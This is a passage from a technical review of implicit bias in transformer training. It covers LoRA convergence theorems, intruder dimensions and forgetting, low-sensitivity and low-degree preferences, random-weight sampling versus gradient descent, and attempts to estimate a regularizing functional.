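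Zeng and Lee also consider freezing the first layer of a random ReLU network and training all the later ones. With probability 1, no setting of the later layers reproduces a one-layer target exactly. This is consistent with the results on random features, because those concern approximation by networks that can be much wider than the target requires.

### What a random interior already supplies

Some transformers can learn a task without any change to their inner matrices. *Algorithmic capabilities of random transformers* freezes every inner weight at its random value and trains only the token embeddings, position embeddings and output weights. The table gives median test accuracy over ten runs for two-layer models. In the retrieval task, the model must find an earlier marker and return the value that followed it.

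| Task | Frozen interior, width 1,024 | Frozen interior, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Only output weights trained, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

The models in the last column are random-feature models, so the exact kernel result applies to them, but they fail at three of the four tasks. The frozen transformers succeed because their input embeddings are also trained. On modular addition, the learned embeddings lie on circles, as they do in fully trained models.

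The paper attributes these results to *subspace selection*, in which the embeddings steer the activations into a few directions where the random network already computes the right function. This works less well when a task needs many directions. The error of random transformers trained to imitate small target transformers rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 32. Of 262,144 arbitrary associations, a frozen model memorized 4.5% and a fully trained one 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a frozen model of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained model of width 32, while the best fully trained models reached 1.35.

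A random $W_0$ can therefore supply much of the computation for an algorithmic task, and a low-rank change might only have to select it. It is unknown whether full training also builds on computations already present in $W_0$.

### Whether training finds a fit

Even when a suitable low-rank change exists, gradient descent might get stuck before finding it, because the loss is not convex in $U$ and $V$. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, rule this out in the kernel regime, under a condition on the rank. Suppose there are $N$ training examples and the network has $K$ outputs. If full fine-tuning has a minimum at all, it has one of rank $r$ with

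$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} \le KN .$$

The proof is a counting argument. In the kernel regime, the $KN$ training outputs are linear in the weight change. Jang and colleagues embed this change in a larger symmetric matrix of rank $r$, which can move in $r(r+1)/2$ independent directions without leaving its column space. If there are more directions than outputs, moving the matrix in some direction leaves every output unchanged. Continuing in that direction eventually lowers the matrix's rank without raising the loss.

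They prove that if LoRA's rank $r$ satisfies $r(r+1)/2 > KN$, every point where gradient descent can normally settle is a global minimum. This holds for almost every tiny random perturbation of the loss, but not necessarily for the original loss. With $N = 32$ examples and $K = 2$ classes, rank 11 is enough. When they fine-tuned linearized versions of the language model RoBERTa-base in this setting, LoRA and full fine-tuning reached the same training loss, but lower ranks took longer.

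The condition is much harder to meet in ordinary language modeling, where each vocabulary entry is an output. For OLMo-2-1B, meeting it on just 32 next-token predictions would require rank 2,533, which is more than the model's hidden size.

This algebra works for any $W_0$, including a random one. The network must also stay close to its linear approximation, which is a harder requirement to meet. Jang and colleagues rely on experiments by Malladi and colleagues, who found that this holds for many, but not all, language tasks when a pretrained model is fine-tuned with suitable prompts. We can't infer from those experiments whether it also holds when training from a random start.

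Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, do without the linear approximation. They assume that full fine-tuning with a nuclear-norm penalty on the change has a global minimum $X_\star$ of low rank $r_\star$. They also assume that, for changes of rank at most $r$ within some distance of $X_\star$, the curvature of the loss lies roughly between two positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\beta < 2\alpha$, LoRA can settle only at the global minimum within that region. Otherwise it may also settle at a worse point $X$, but only one that uses its full rank, with

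$$\sigma_r(X) \ge \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\,\sigma_{r_\star}(X).$$

At rank 8, the estimated $\beta/\alpha$ is about 8. If $r_\star = 3$, the eighth singular value of a bad solution must be at least a quarter as large as the third, so the failure would be easy to spot. At rank 64, the estimate of $\alpha$ is negative, and the theorem no longer applies. The estimates come from 1,000 random samples, which can easily miss the worst directions.

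In an experiment on sentiment classification, LoRA with the usual zero initialization reached the low-rank solution. Initializing both factors with large random values led to a high-rank, large-norm solution that did poorly on test data, but smaller nonzero initializations avoided this. Kim and colleagues argue that zero initialization helps because $X_\star$ should be near zero and bad solutions are farther away. A small $X_\star$ is plausible for a pretrained model that needs only a small adjustment, but there is no similar reason to expect one when $W_0$ is random.

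### Which fit training chooses

Little about implicit bias follows from these theorems. When there is no penalty, Kim and colleagues' curvature assumption even prevents their region from containing more than one perfect fit of rank at most $r$, so training has no choice of perfect fits there. The gradient is zero at any perfect fit, so two different ones in the region would violate the lower bound $\alpha$.

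The two-weight model from the beginning shows how LoRA can affect the choice. The datum is $x = (1,2)$ with target 5, and the frozen weights are $(3,0)$. Full training ends at $(3.4, 0.8)$, the nearest fit. In LoRA form, the weights are

$$w = (3,0) + u\,(v_1, v_2),$$

with $u = 0$ and $v = (s, 0)$ at the start. A matrix with one row has rank at most one, so the rank limit excludes nothing. Gradient flow moves $v$ only along $(1,2)$ and conserves $\|v\|^2 - u^2$, which is enough to calculate where it ends:

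| Initial size $s$ | Trained weights | Output on $(2,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| toward 0 | (3.4, 0.8) | 6 |
| 0.1 | (3.48, 0.76) | 6.19 |
| 1 | (4.12, 0.44) | 7.79 |
| 10 | (5.00, 0.00) | 10.00 |

These runs all start from the same function and fit the same datum, so a functional that predicts what LoRA learns must depend on the random factor's initialization, even when $W_0$ and $f_0$ are known.

When $V_0$ is large, it hardly moves, and an exact functional is available in the kernel regime. Let $G(x)$ now be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the matrix at $W_0$. The change in the output is the inner product of $U$ with the fixed features $G(x)V_0$. By the nearest-solution theorem, gradient descent finds the smallest correction to $f_0$ in the norm of the kernel

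$$K_V(x,x') = \langle G(x)V_0,\; G(x')V_0\rangle .$$

This kernel depends on $W_0$ and $V_0$ but not on the labels. If the entries of $V_0$ have variance $1/r$, the kernel's average over random draws of $V_0$ equals the kernel of full fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues note that this kind of analysis requires a rank of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ to approximate full fine-tuning to accuracy $\varepsilon$, so an error of 10% would require a rank on the order of 100. The characterization also holds for a random $W_0$, as long as the linear approximation does, but it describes the regime in which $V$ stays essentially at $V_0$.

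Weight decay on the factors leads to a different functional. By the nuclear-norm identity, it penalizes the nuclear norm of the change $UV^\top$ alone, not of the whole matrix. At a global minimum with a vanishing penalty, LoRA therefore minimizes

$$R(f) = \min\big\{\|\Delta\|_* : W_0 + \Delta \text{ computes } f,\ \mathrm{rank}\,\Delta \le r\big\}$$

among the fits it can reach. This too is independent of the labels and holds for any $W_0$. For a transformer, however, it remains a minimization over weights, and several functions can tie. In the two-weight example there is no tie. Weight decay steadily shrinks the part of $v$ perpendicular to $(1,2)$, and the data never restore it, so every row of the table would eventually end near $(3.4, 0.8)$ under a small penalty.

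The penalty greatly reduces the rank of the change. Kim and colleagues fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on sentiment classification with a nuclear-norm penalty on the change. The highest rank of any matrix's change was 749 with no penalty, 107 at strength 0.001, 5 at 0.005 and 1 at 0.1. The 749 is partly due to small noise, which easily raises the exact rank.

They also prove that weight decay puts an upper bound on the approximate rank if training converges, but the bound is far too loose to explain these numbers. With a batch size of 16, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, it allows a rank of about 5.9 million for an approximation within 10%. They argue that weight decay and the zero start play a role, but leave a more rigorous analysis to future work.

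More is known about the directions of the factors in a linear model. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently*, assume that the target equals $W_0$ plus an unknown matrix of rank $r_\star$. They compare LoRA with $G$, the first gradient of full fine-tuning. The factor that starts at zero stays in the $r_\star$-dimensional singular subspace of $G$ on its side of the product, because its first update lies there and each later update combines directions from that subspace with directions already in the factor.

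The random factor starts outside the corresponding subspace on the other side and has to turn toward it. Zhang, Liu and Chen prove that this happens early in training if the factor starts small enough and $r \ge 2r_\star$. The required size scales as $d^{-3\kappa/4 - 1/2}$, where $d$ is the input dimension and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of $G$. At $d = 1{,}024$, ignoring other factors in the bound, the required size is about $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for $\kappa = 1$ and $3 \times 10^{-11}$ for $\kappa = 4$. Entries in an ordinary Gaussian initialization have a typical size of about 0.03.

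The alignment theorem is for a setting with more examples than input dimensions and no label noise, so the data determine the target uniquely. It therefore describes the path to the solution, not which of several solutions training selects. The proof does not require a pretrained $W_0$, but the assumption that the target differs from $W_0$ by a low-rank matrix practically does, because the difference between a fixed target and an independent Gaussian matrix has full rank with probability 1.

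LoRA-One, a method based on this result, starts both factors at the leading singular vectors of $G$ and subtracts their product from $W_0$, so training still begins at the pretrained function. On LLaMA 2-7B with rank 8, it beat ordinary LoRA by 6.9 percentage points on school mathematics and 5.4 on programming. LoRA-One also changes the optimizer, so the starting point may not account for all of the improvement.

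### Equal accuracy, different functions

Two fine-tuned models can do equally well on a new task and still behave differently elsewhere. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods in RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks and in LLaMA 2-7B on mathematics and programming. The RoBERTa models reach equal accuracy on the new tasks. Matching accuracy is a looser condition than matching training loss, but it is closer to comparing the functions the models compute.

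In the LoRA models, some of the strongest singular vectors are unlike any singular vector of the pretrained matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues call them *intruder dimensions*. Adding a spike to a random matrix also produces such a vector, because the spike's direction overlaps only slightly with each of the old singular vectors. Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruder dimensions among the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix. LoRA produced them in LLaMA 2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, but not when trained on mathematics at rank 2,048, where the matrices resembled fully fine-tuned ones.

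Shuttleworth and colleagues also measured how much the models forgot, using the loss on a sample of the pretraining text for RoBERTa and accuracy on unrelated reasoning tests for LLaMA. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, but with a large learning rate it developed more intruder dimensions and forgot more, without any gain in test accuracy. Across one set of RoBERTa runs, the rank correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and forgetting was 0.97.

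An intervention supports a causal link between intruder dimensions and forgetting. In a LLaMA model fine-tuned on mathematics at rank 256, reducing the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. The new task therefore barely constrains the strength of the intruder dimensions, but behavior on other text depends heavily on it.

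LoRA's advantage disappeared when RoBERTa learned six tasks in sequence, with each adapter merged into the weights before the next task. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at low ranks, as intruder dimensions accumulated. These experiments require a pretrained $W_0$, because a randomly initialized network has not yet learned anything it could forget.

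Whether full fine-tuning preserves the main pretrained directions is less clear. Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned LLaMA 3-8B on commonsense questions in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*. The largest singular values grew and the others hardly changed, but the top singular vectors after training were nearly perpendicular to those before it. Si and colleagues compare only vectors with the same rank, whereas Shuttleworth and colleagues compare each new vector with all the old ones. If two vectors with singular values of 10 and 9.9 swapped ranks but kept their directions, both directions would appear completely changed under the first method and unchanged under the second.

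Swaps may not explain the whole disagreement. They should be more common among directions with smaller singular values, because those values tend to lie closer together, yet Si and colleagues found these directions well preserved. The two papers also use different models and training data.

Shuttleworth and colleagues report that the adapter's random seed did not affect the spectral structure they measured, but models with similar spectra can still compute different functions.

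## Which functions transformers prefer, before and after training

Some researchers measure a network's function directly instead of inferring it from the weights. Much of this work studies functions of bit strings, whose simplicity can be defined exactly. It finds that transformers are biased toward functions whose output seldom changes when one input bit is flipped, and that some of this bias exists before training.

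### Sensitivity and degree on three bits

A Boolean function $f$ maps every string of $n$ bits to a single bit, with each bit written as 1 or −1. The *sensitivity* of $f$ at a string is the number of single-bit flips that would change the output. The average sensitivity over all strings, divided by $n$, is the chance that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the output. For most functions on long strings, this chance is close to one half.

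Every such function is also a unique weighted sum of products of bits,

$$f(x) = \sum_U c_U \prod_{i \in U} x_i ,$$

where $U$ ranges over the sets of positions. The *Fourier degree* of $f$ is the size of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient. Flipping bit $i$ reverses the terms that contain $x_i$ and leaves the others alone, and it follows that the average sensitivity equals $\sum_U |U|\, c_U^2$. Here are three functions of three bits:

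| Function | Formula | Average sensitivity | Divided by $n$ | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | $x_1$ | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Majority | $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3$ | 1.5 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Parity | $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Flipping any input bit changes the parity, but the function that returns the first bit changes only when that bit is flipped. On three bits, majority has the same degree as parity but half its average sensitivity, so the two measures don't always order functions the same way. The gap in sensitivity widens with string length $n$, because majority's average sensitivity grows like $\sqrt n$ and parity's equals $n$.

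### Transformers compared with other architectures

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels. Both architectures fitted every label. Sensitivity rose during training in both, but the transformers ended at much lower values. The labels can't explain this difference, because they give almost no information about how flipping one bit should affect the output. The chance that such a dataset contains even one pair of strings differing in a single bit is about 1 in 55,000.

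Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, extend the measure to images and text. They add Gaussian noise to one image patch or word embedding at a time and count how often the predicted class changes.

| Data | Transformers | Other architectures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0014, 0.0050 | ResNet-18 0.0827, ConvMixer 0.0829, DenseNet-121 0.3673 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0098 | Convolutional 0.0453, fully connected 0.0505 and 0.0559 |
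| ImageNet | 0.0191 | ConvNext 0.0342 |
| Sentence pairs (MRPC) | 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
| Question pairs (QQP) | 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

The noise level varies between datasets, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. The CIFAR-10 networks had similar training accuracy. ConvMixer also cuts images into patches but has no attention, so using patches doesn't by itself produce low sensitivity.

These results are compatible with Bombari and Mondelli's theorem that random attention is more sensitive to single words than a random fully connected layer. The theorem concerns the most damaging change to a token, chosen with knowledge of the weights. Vasudeva and colleagues average over random noise, which will rarely produce such a change.

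Low sensitivity is also different from depending on few tokens. Vasudeva and colleagues built sequences that a one-layer attention model could classify in two ways, by a rare but reliable token or by a majority vote among common ones. The model used whichever rule was less sensitive, even when that was the vote, which depends on more tokens. However, the less sensitive rule also had the stronger signal in each sequence. When the reliable-token rule was less sensitive, each sequence had three reliable tokens and a vote won by one. When the vote was less sensitive, each had one reliable token and a vote won by seven. A preference for wide margins would therefore predict the same choices.

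The preference for low-sensitivity functions helps with some kinds of noise and hurts with others. When Bhattamishra and colleagues added 10% noise to the training labels of functions that depend on only a few bits, transformers still generalized almost perfectly, while LSTMs overfitted. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that when the errors are in the input bits, transformers learn some functions and fail on others, and argues that their low-sensitivity bias makes them fundamentally less able to learn from such data. A plausible reason is that input errors make the best prediction from the noisy bits less sensitive than the true function. If each bit is wrong 10% of the time, that prediction multiplies each term of degree $k$ in the true function by $0.8^k$.

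### Why sensitive functions need precise weights

Transformers can represent parity but have great difficulty learning it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes this difficulty to how precisely the weights must be set.

Suppose a head attends equally to all $n$ bits and outputs their average. Flipping one bit changes the average by $2/n$, which is 0.02 for 100 bits and 0.002 for 1,000. To compute parity from the average, the rest of the network has to switch between 1 and −1 each time the average changes by this amount. An error in the weights that shifts the average by $2/n$ reverses every answer.

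The general proof has the same structure. With bounded weights and no layer normalization, one bit can change the output at another position by only about $1/n$. Layer normalization can magnify this change, because it divides activations by their standard deviation, which can be tiny. Hahn and Rofin show that for fixed weights, the average squared magnification must grow at least roughly like $\sqrt n$ for the network to compute parity. The same magnification applies to small errors in the weights.

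Let $T_\theta$ be a transformer with outputs of 1 and −1 and average sensitivity $s_n$ on strings of length $n$. Let $\Delta$ be a change to the weights in a random direction, of length $\rho$. If the width is more than 12 times the number of layers, then

$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\, \liminf_{n \to \infty}\; \mathbb{E}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2 \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{s_n}{n} - \epsilon ,$$

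where $\epsilon$ falls exponentially with the width. For parity the right-hand side is close to 1, which is the error of a network that outputs 0 on every string. For the first bit and for majority, $s_n/n$ goes to zero and the bound is empty.

The limit in string length is taken before the limit in the size of the change. This order matters because, at any fixed length, a small enough change can leave the function intact. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, the loss became steeper around networks trained on parity as the strings got longer, but not around networks trained on majority. They also find that the problem disappears when the model can write down intermediate results.

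If the trained weights have the form $W_0 + UV^\top$, a random change to $W_0$ with $U$ and $V$ held fixed changes them by the same amount. When the network computes parity on long strings, even a tiny change of this kind ruins the computation, so $UV^\top$ has to match the particular $W_0$ very precisely. The theorem imposes no such requirement for functions of low sensitivity, so theories that describe $W_0$ only by its distribution are more likely to work for those functions.

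### The fit of lowest degree

Suppose every training string has $x_2 = 1$. The functions $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$ then agree on all the training data but differ whenever $x_2 = -1$. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) studies which function a network learns in such cases. Its candidate is the *minimum degree-profile interpolator*, the exact fit with the least squared weight on terms of the highest degree, with ties broken by the next highest degree, and so on. In this example, it is $x_1$. More generally, this interpolator treats bits that never vary in the training data as constants.

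The paper proves versions of this result for random-feature models and diagonal linear networks. For transformers, the evidence is experimental.

The kernel norm explains the random-feature case. Suppose the kernel depends only on the inner product of two inputs, and let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be its eigenvalues for products of one and two bits. A fit $a\,x_1 + b\,x_1x_2$ with $a + b = 1$ has squared norm $a^2/\lambda_1 + b^2/\lambda_2$, which is smallest at

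$$b = \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}.$$

With $d$ bits, $\lambda_2$ is typically smaller than $\lambda_1$ by a factor of about $d$. For 40 bits, $b$ is about 0.024, and it approaches zero as $d$ grows.

The corresponding theory for attention is weaker. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that in the kernel regime of a transformer with linear attention, the kernel's eigenvalues never increase with degree within the even degrees or within the odd degrees. So $x_1$ ranks at least as high as $x_1x_2x_3$, but the theorem doesn't determine how $x_1$ ranks against $x_1x_2$. The theorem also doesn't cover training that changes the features, and neither does the permutation symmetry that makes word order harder to learn for infinitely wide attention.

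The degree profile still comes closer to a functional $R$ than any other measure in this line of work, because it ranks all functions before any labels are known. Its predictions can also be tested on longer inputs. If the later positions never vary during training, the lowest-degree fit does not depend on them. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that this fit fails on longer inputs whenever the target depends on those positions.

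### Functions that fill more of weight space

One explanation of these preferences is that simple functions occupy more of weight space, which would favor them even without gradient descent. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes $f$. If we redraw the weights until the network fits the training data, the probability of ending with a particular fitting function $f$ is proportional to $P(f)$.

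A single unit $\mathrm{sign}(w \cdot x)$ with three input bits and Gaussian weights computes $x_1$ with probability 10.8%, majority with probability 4.4%, and parity never. If the training strings are $(1,1,1)$, $(1,1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,1)$, all labeled 1, then $x_1$ and majority are the only functions the unit can compute that fit them. Redrawing the weights until the unit fits all three strings therefore gives $x_1$ in 71% of runs and majority in 29%.

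On the same data, the weights under gradient descent with logistic loss converge in direction to the max-margin solution, $(1, 0, 0)$, so in the limit the model learns $x_1$ from every initialization. Both methods are biased toward the less sensitive function, but only gradient descent always learns it.

Bhattamishra and colleagues measured the sensitivity of random transformers and LSTMs, mostly on 20-bit strings. When they drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers were far more concentrated at low sensitivity than the LSTMs. With the small weights used in practice, both architectures had low sensitivity and the gap was narrower. Sensitivity may be low before training partly because the output hardly varies. For example, a function that gives the same answer on 95% of strings, with the exceptions scattered at random, has a normalized sensitivity of only about 0.095.

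Not all random networks tend to compute simple functions. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) find in *Neural Redshift* that random ReLU networks compute smooth, low-frequency functions at every depth and weight size they tried. With tanh or sine units, larger weights and more layers make the functions much more complex. Residual connections lower the complexity, and layer normalization makes it independent of weight size. Multiplying activations together, as attention does, raises the complexity.

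Untrained GPT-2 models follow a similar pattern. Their text is fairly repetitive by default, more repetitive with ReLU units, and less repetitive with tanh or sine units.

These preferences partly carry over to trained networks. On a task with a rapidly alternating target, ReLU networks fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs, while some networks with other activations generalized. Teney and colleagues also started a simplicity-biased network from weights that compute a complex function. After training, the network no longer computed a complex function, which suggests that the architecture matters more here than the complexity of the initial function. Teney and colleagues don't rule out a separate contribution from gradient descent.

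### What a particular random start leaves behind

Low sensitivity appears across random seeds, but untrained transformers also have preferences that depend on the seed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* gave untrained models 10,000 random sequences and recorded the most likely next token for each. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the most frequent token would make up about 0.04% of predictions by chance. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, it made up between 4% and 10%. The paper calls the effect consistent across architectures, but in a small LLaMA-2-style model the share was only 0.06% to 0.09%.

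The main cause is that ReLU and similar units treat positive and negative inputs differently. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the hidden vectors of unrelated inputs tend to point the same way. After one random ReLU layer, two independent inputs have an average cosine similarity of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, while with tanh it is zero. Nearly uniform attention then averages over $T$ tokens, which preserves what they share and cancels much of the rest. This raises the similarity to

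$$\frac{T}{T + \pi - 1},$$

or 0.98 for 128 tokens. The shared direction happens to favor some token, and a new draw of the internal weights favors another.

The weak trace these preferences leave after training is also specific to the seed. The paper trained four models from different seeds on the same data in the same order, then compared their final hidden activations on random inputs with those of the untrained networks. In a statistical test, each model matched its own starting network, and no model matched another's starting network in the pairs tested. Activations on random inputs may have little effect on ordinary text, but this is direct evidence that a trained transformer depends on its particular $W_0$ and not only on the distribution $W_0$ was drawn from.

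If the bias can be described by a functional $R(f - f_0)$, the general preference for low sensitivity would belong in $R$ and the favored token in $f_0$.

### Random sampling against gradient descent

Drawing random weights repeatedly until a transformer fits realistic data is infeasible. The probability that random weights match 1,000 binary labels, averaged over all possible labelings, is $2^{-1000}$. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares sampling with gradient descent in matrix factorization, where a theoretical answer is possible.

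Suppose three entries of a 2-by-2 matrix equal ½ and the fourth is missing. The matrix has rank one only if the missing entry is also ½. Gradient descent on two factor matrices, initialized near zero, approaches this value. Another method is to sample random factors until their product matches the three known entries. If the factors are very wide, each entry of the product is a sum of many terms, and the four entries behave like independent Gaussian variables. The known entries then give no information about the fourth, so sampling fills it in at random.

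Alexander and colleagues prove that for linear, tanh and other antisymmetric activations, the probability that sampling generalizes well falls as width grows, toward what it would be without any training data. This holds for a fixed tolerance on the training error. With Gaussian weights, the gap between the two probabilities shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$. By contrast, a known theorem guarantees that gradient descent succeeds on a two-layer linear version of the problem.

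Unlike width, depth improves sampling. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, because its largest singular value outgrows the others. If the true matrix has rank one and the measurements are sufficiently informative, the chance that sampling fails falls in proportion to one over the depth. The proof applies only to linear networks, with the product rescaled to a fixed size. In experiments with 5-by-5 matrices and 15 measurements, sampling got worse with width and better with depth, as predicted.

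The gradient descent that beats sampling here starts from very small weights, while sampling uses weights of ordinary size, so the comparison also changes the scale of the weights. Woodworth and colleagues found that gradient descent from large weights leaves unobserved entries at their random values, so it would probably fail on wide factors too.

Transformers are both wide and deep, so we can't infer their behavior from the wide limit or the deep limit alone. Experiments on ordinary networks have also given conflicting results. Alexander and colleagues describe one study in which sampling generalized as well as gradient descent, and a later one that found flaws in that comparison and in which sampling did worse, especially in wide networks.

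### Equal loss, different features

In language models, training can also favor some solutions over others that make the same predictions. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) pretrained transformers with 235 million parameters to fill in missing words in an artificial language. They knew the language's exact probabilities, so they could check that the models had nearly reached the lowest possible loss. They also tested how well the models' features helped identify grammatical symbols.

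| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with an adversarial objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose features are just the correct probabilities, and it has the best loss but the worst features. The adversarial objective was designed to spoil performance on later tasks, so the second row shows only that less useful solutions with equally good loss exist. In a more natural comparison on a collection of books, models trained with and without weight decay and dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) both reached a loss of 1.85. After fine-tuning on a question-answering task, they scored 84.4% and 83.0%, respectively.

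Liu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise in stochastic gradient descent. Even a perfect language model can't predict every word, so its gradients keep fluctuating. At a minimum of the loss, the covariance of these fluctuations equals the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, so the noise is largest in the directions where the loss curves most. With a small learning rate, the weights slowly drift along the set of minima toward points where the sum of curvatures is smaller. In their experiments, which used AdamW, this sum was 8.0 after standard training and 19.3 after adversarial training.

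Every minimum in Liu and colleagues' theorem predicts the same probabilities on the pretraining data, so the drift toward flat minima selects between different features for the same predictions. Combining this theorem with Hahn and Rofin's therefore doesn't show that the drift produces low sensitivity. A functional $R(f)$ that depends only on predictions on the pretraining data has the same value for all these models, even though they lead to different functions after fine-tuning.

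### From a preference to a functional

Transformers' low sensitivity doesn't mean that training minimizes sensitivity. In the experiment with 1,000 random labels, the least sensitive functions that fit the data are nearly constant. One such function outputs 1 everywhere except on the roughly 500 training strings labeled −1. Its normalized sensitivity is about one in a billion, which would look like zero in any measurement. But the transformers' sensitivity rose measurably during training.

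The same objection applies where transformers generalize well. The parity of four bits out of 40 has a normalized sensitivity of 0.1. A function that is constant on all but a tiny fraction of inputs could fit any realistic training set with far lower sensitivity, yet transformers can learn the parity. Their solutions are less sensitive than an LSTM's, but if they minimized sensitivity while fitting the data, they would not learn the parity.

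Another candidate is $R(f) = -\log P(f)$, which depends on the distribution of $W_0$ and not on the labels. Minimizing it would mean always choosing the most probable function that fits the training data. Random sampling doesn't do this, as the 71% in the three-bit example shows, and nobody has shown that gradient descent does it for transformers.

One could also try to estimate a functional from training. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) assume that the trained weights minimize the loss plus some unknown penalty. The gradients of the loss and the penalty must then cancel, so one can fit the penalty's coefficients to the measured gradient of the loss.

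If training on the earlier datum $x = (1, 2)$ with target 5 starts from zero and stops at $(0.83, 1.67)$, the gradient of half the squared error there is $(-0.83, -1.67)$, the negative of the weights. The gradient of the penalty $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ equals the weights, so the two gradients cancel and the stopping point is exactly the minimum of half the squared error plus the penalty.

The method recovered known penalties in ReLU networks when the penalties were neither very weak nor very strong, and its results matched the theory of early stopping in linear regression. It was less successful with dropout. A penalty on squared weights explained only a small part of the gradient, and networks retrained with that penalty instead of dropout did not match the original networks' test performance.

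This method has a more basic limitation. The gradient of the loss is zero at every exact fit, so the estimated penalty is zero too. The estimate is therefore the same at $(1, 2)$ and $(3.4, 0.8)$, the two solutions that gradient descent reached from different starts. Rudoler and colleagues can also measure how each step departs from gradient flow, which reveals the effects of step size and other changes to the procedure. This version can't detect the bias of gradient flow either, because the departure is zero for gradient flow itself.
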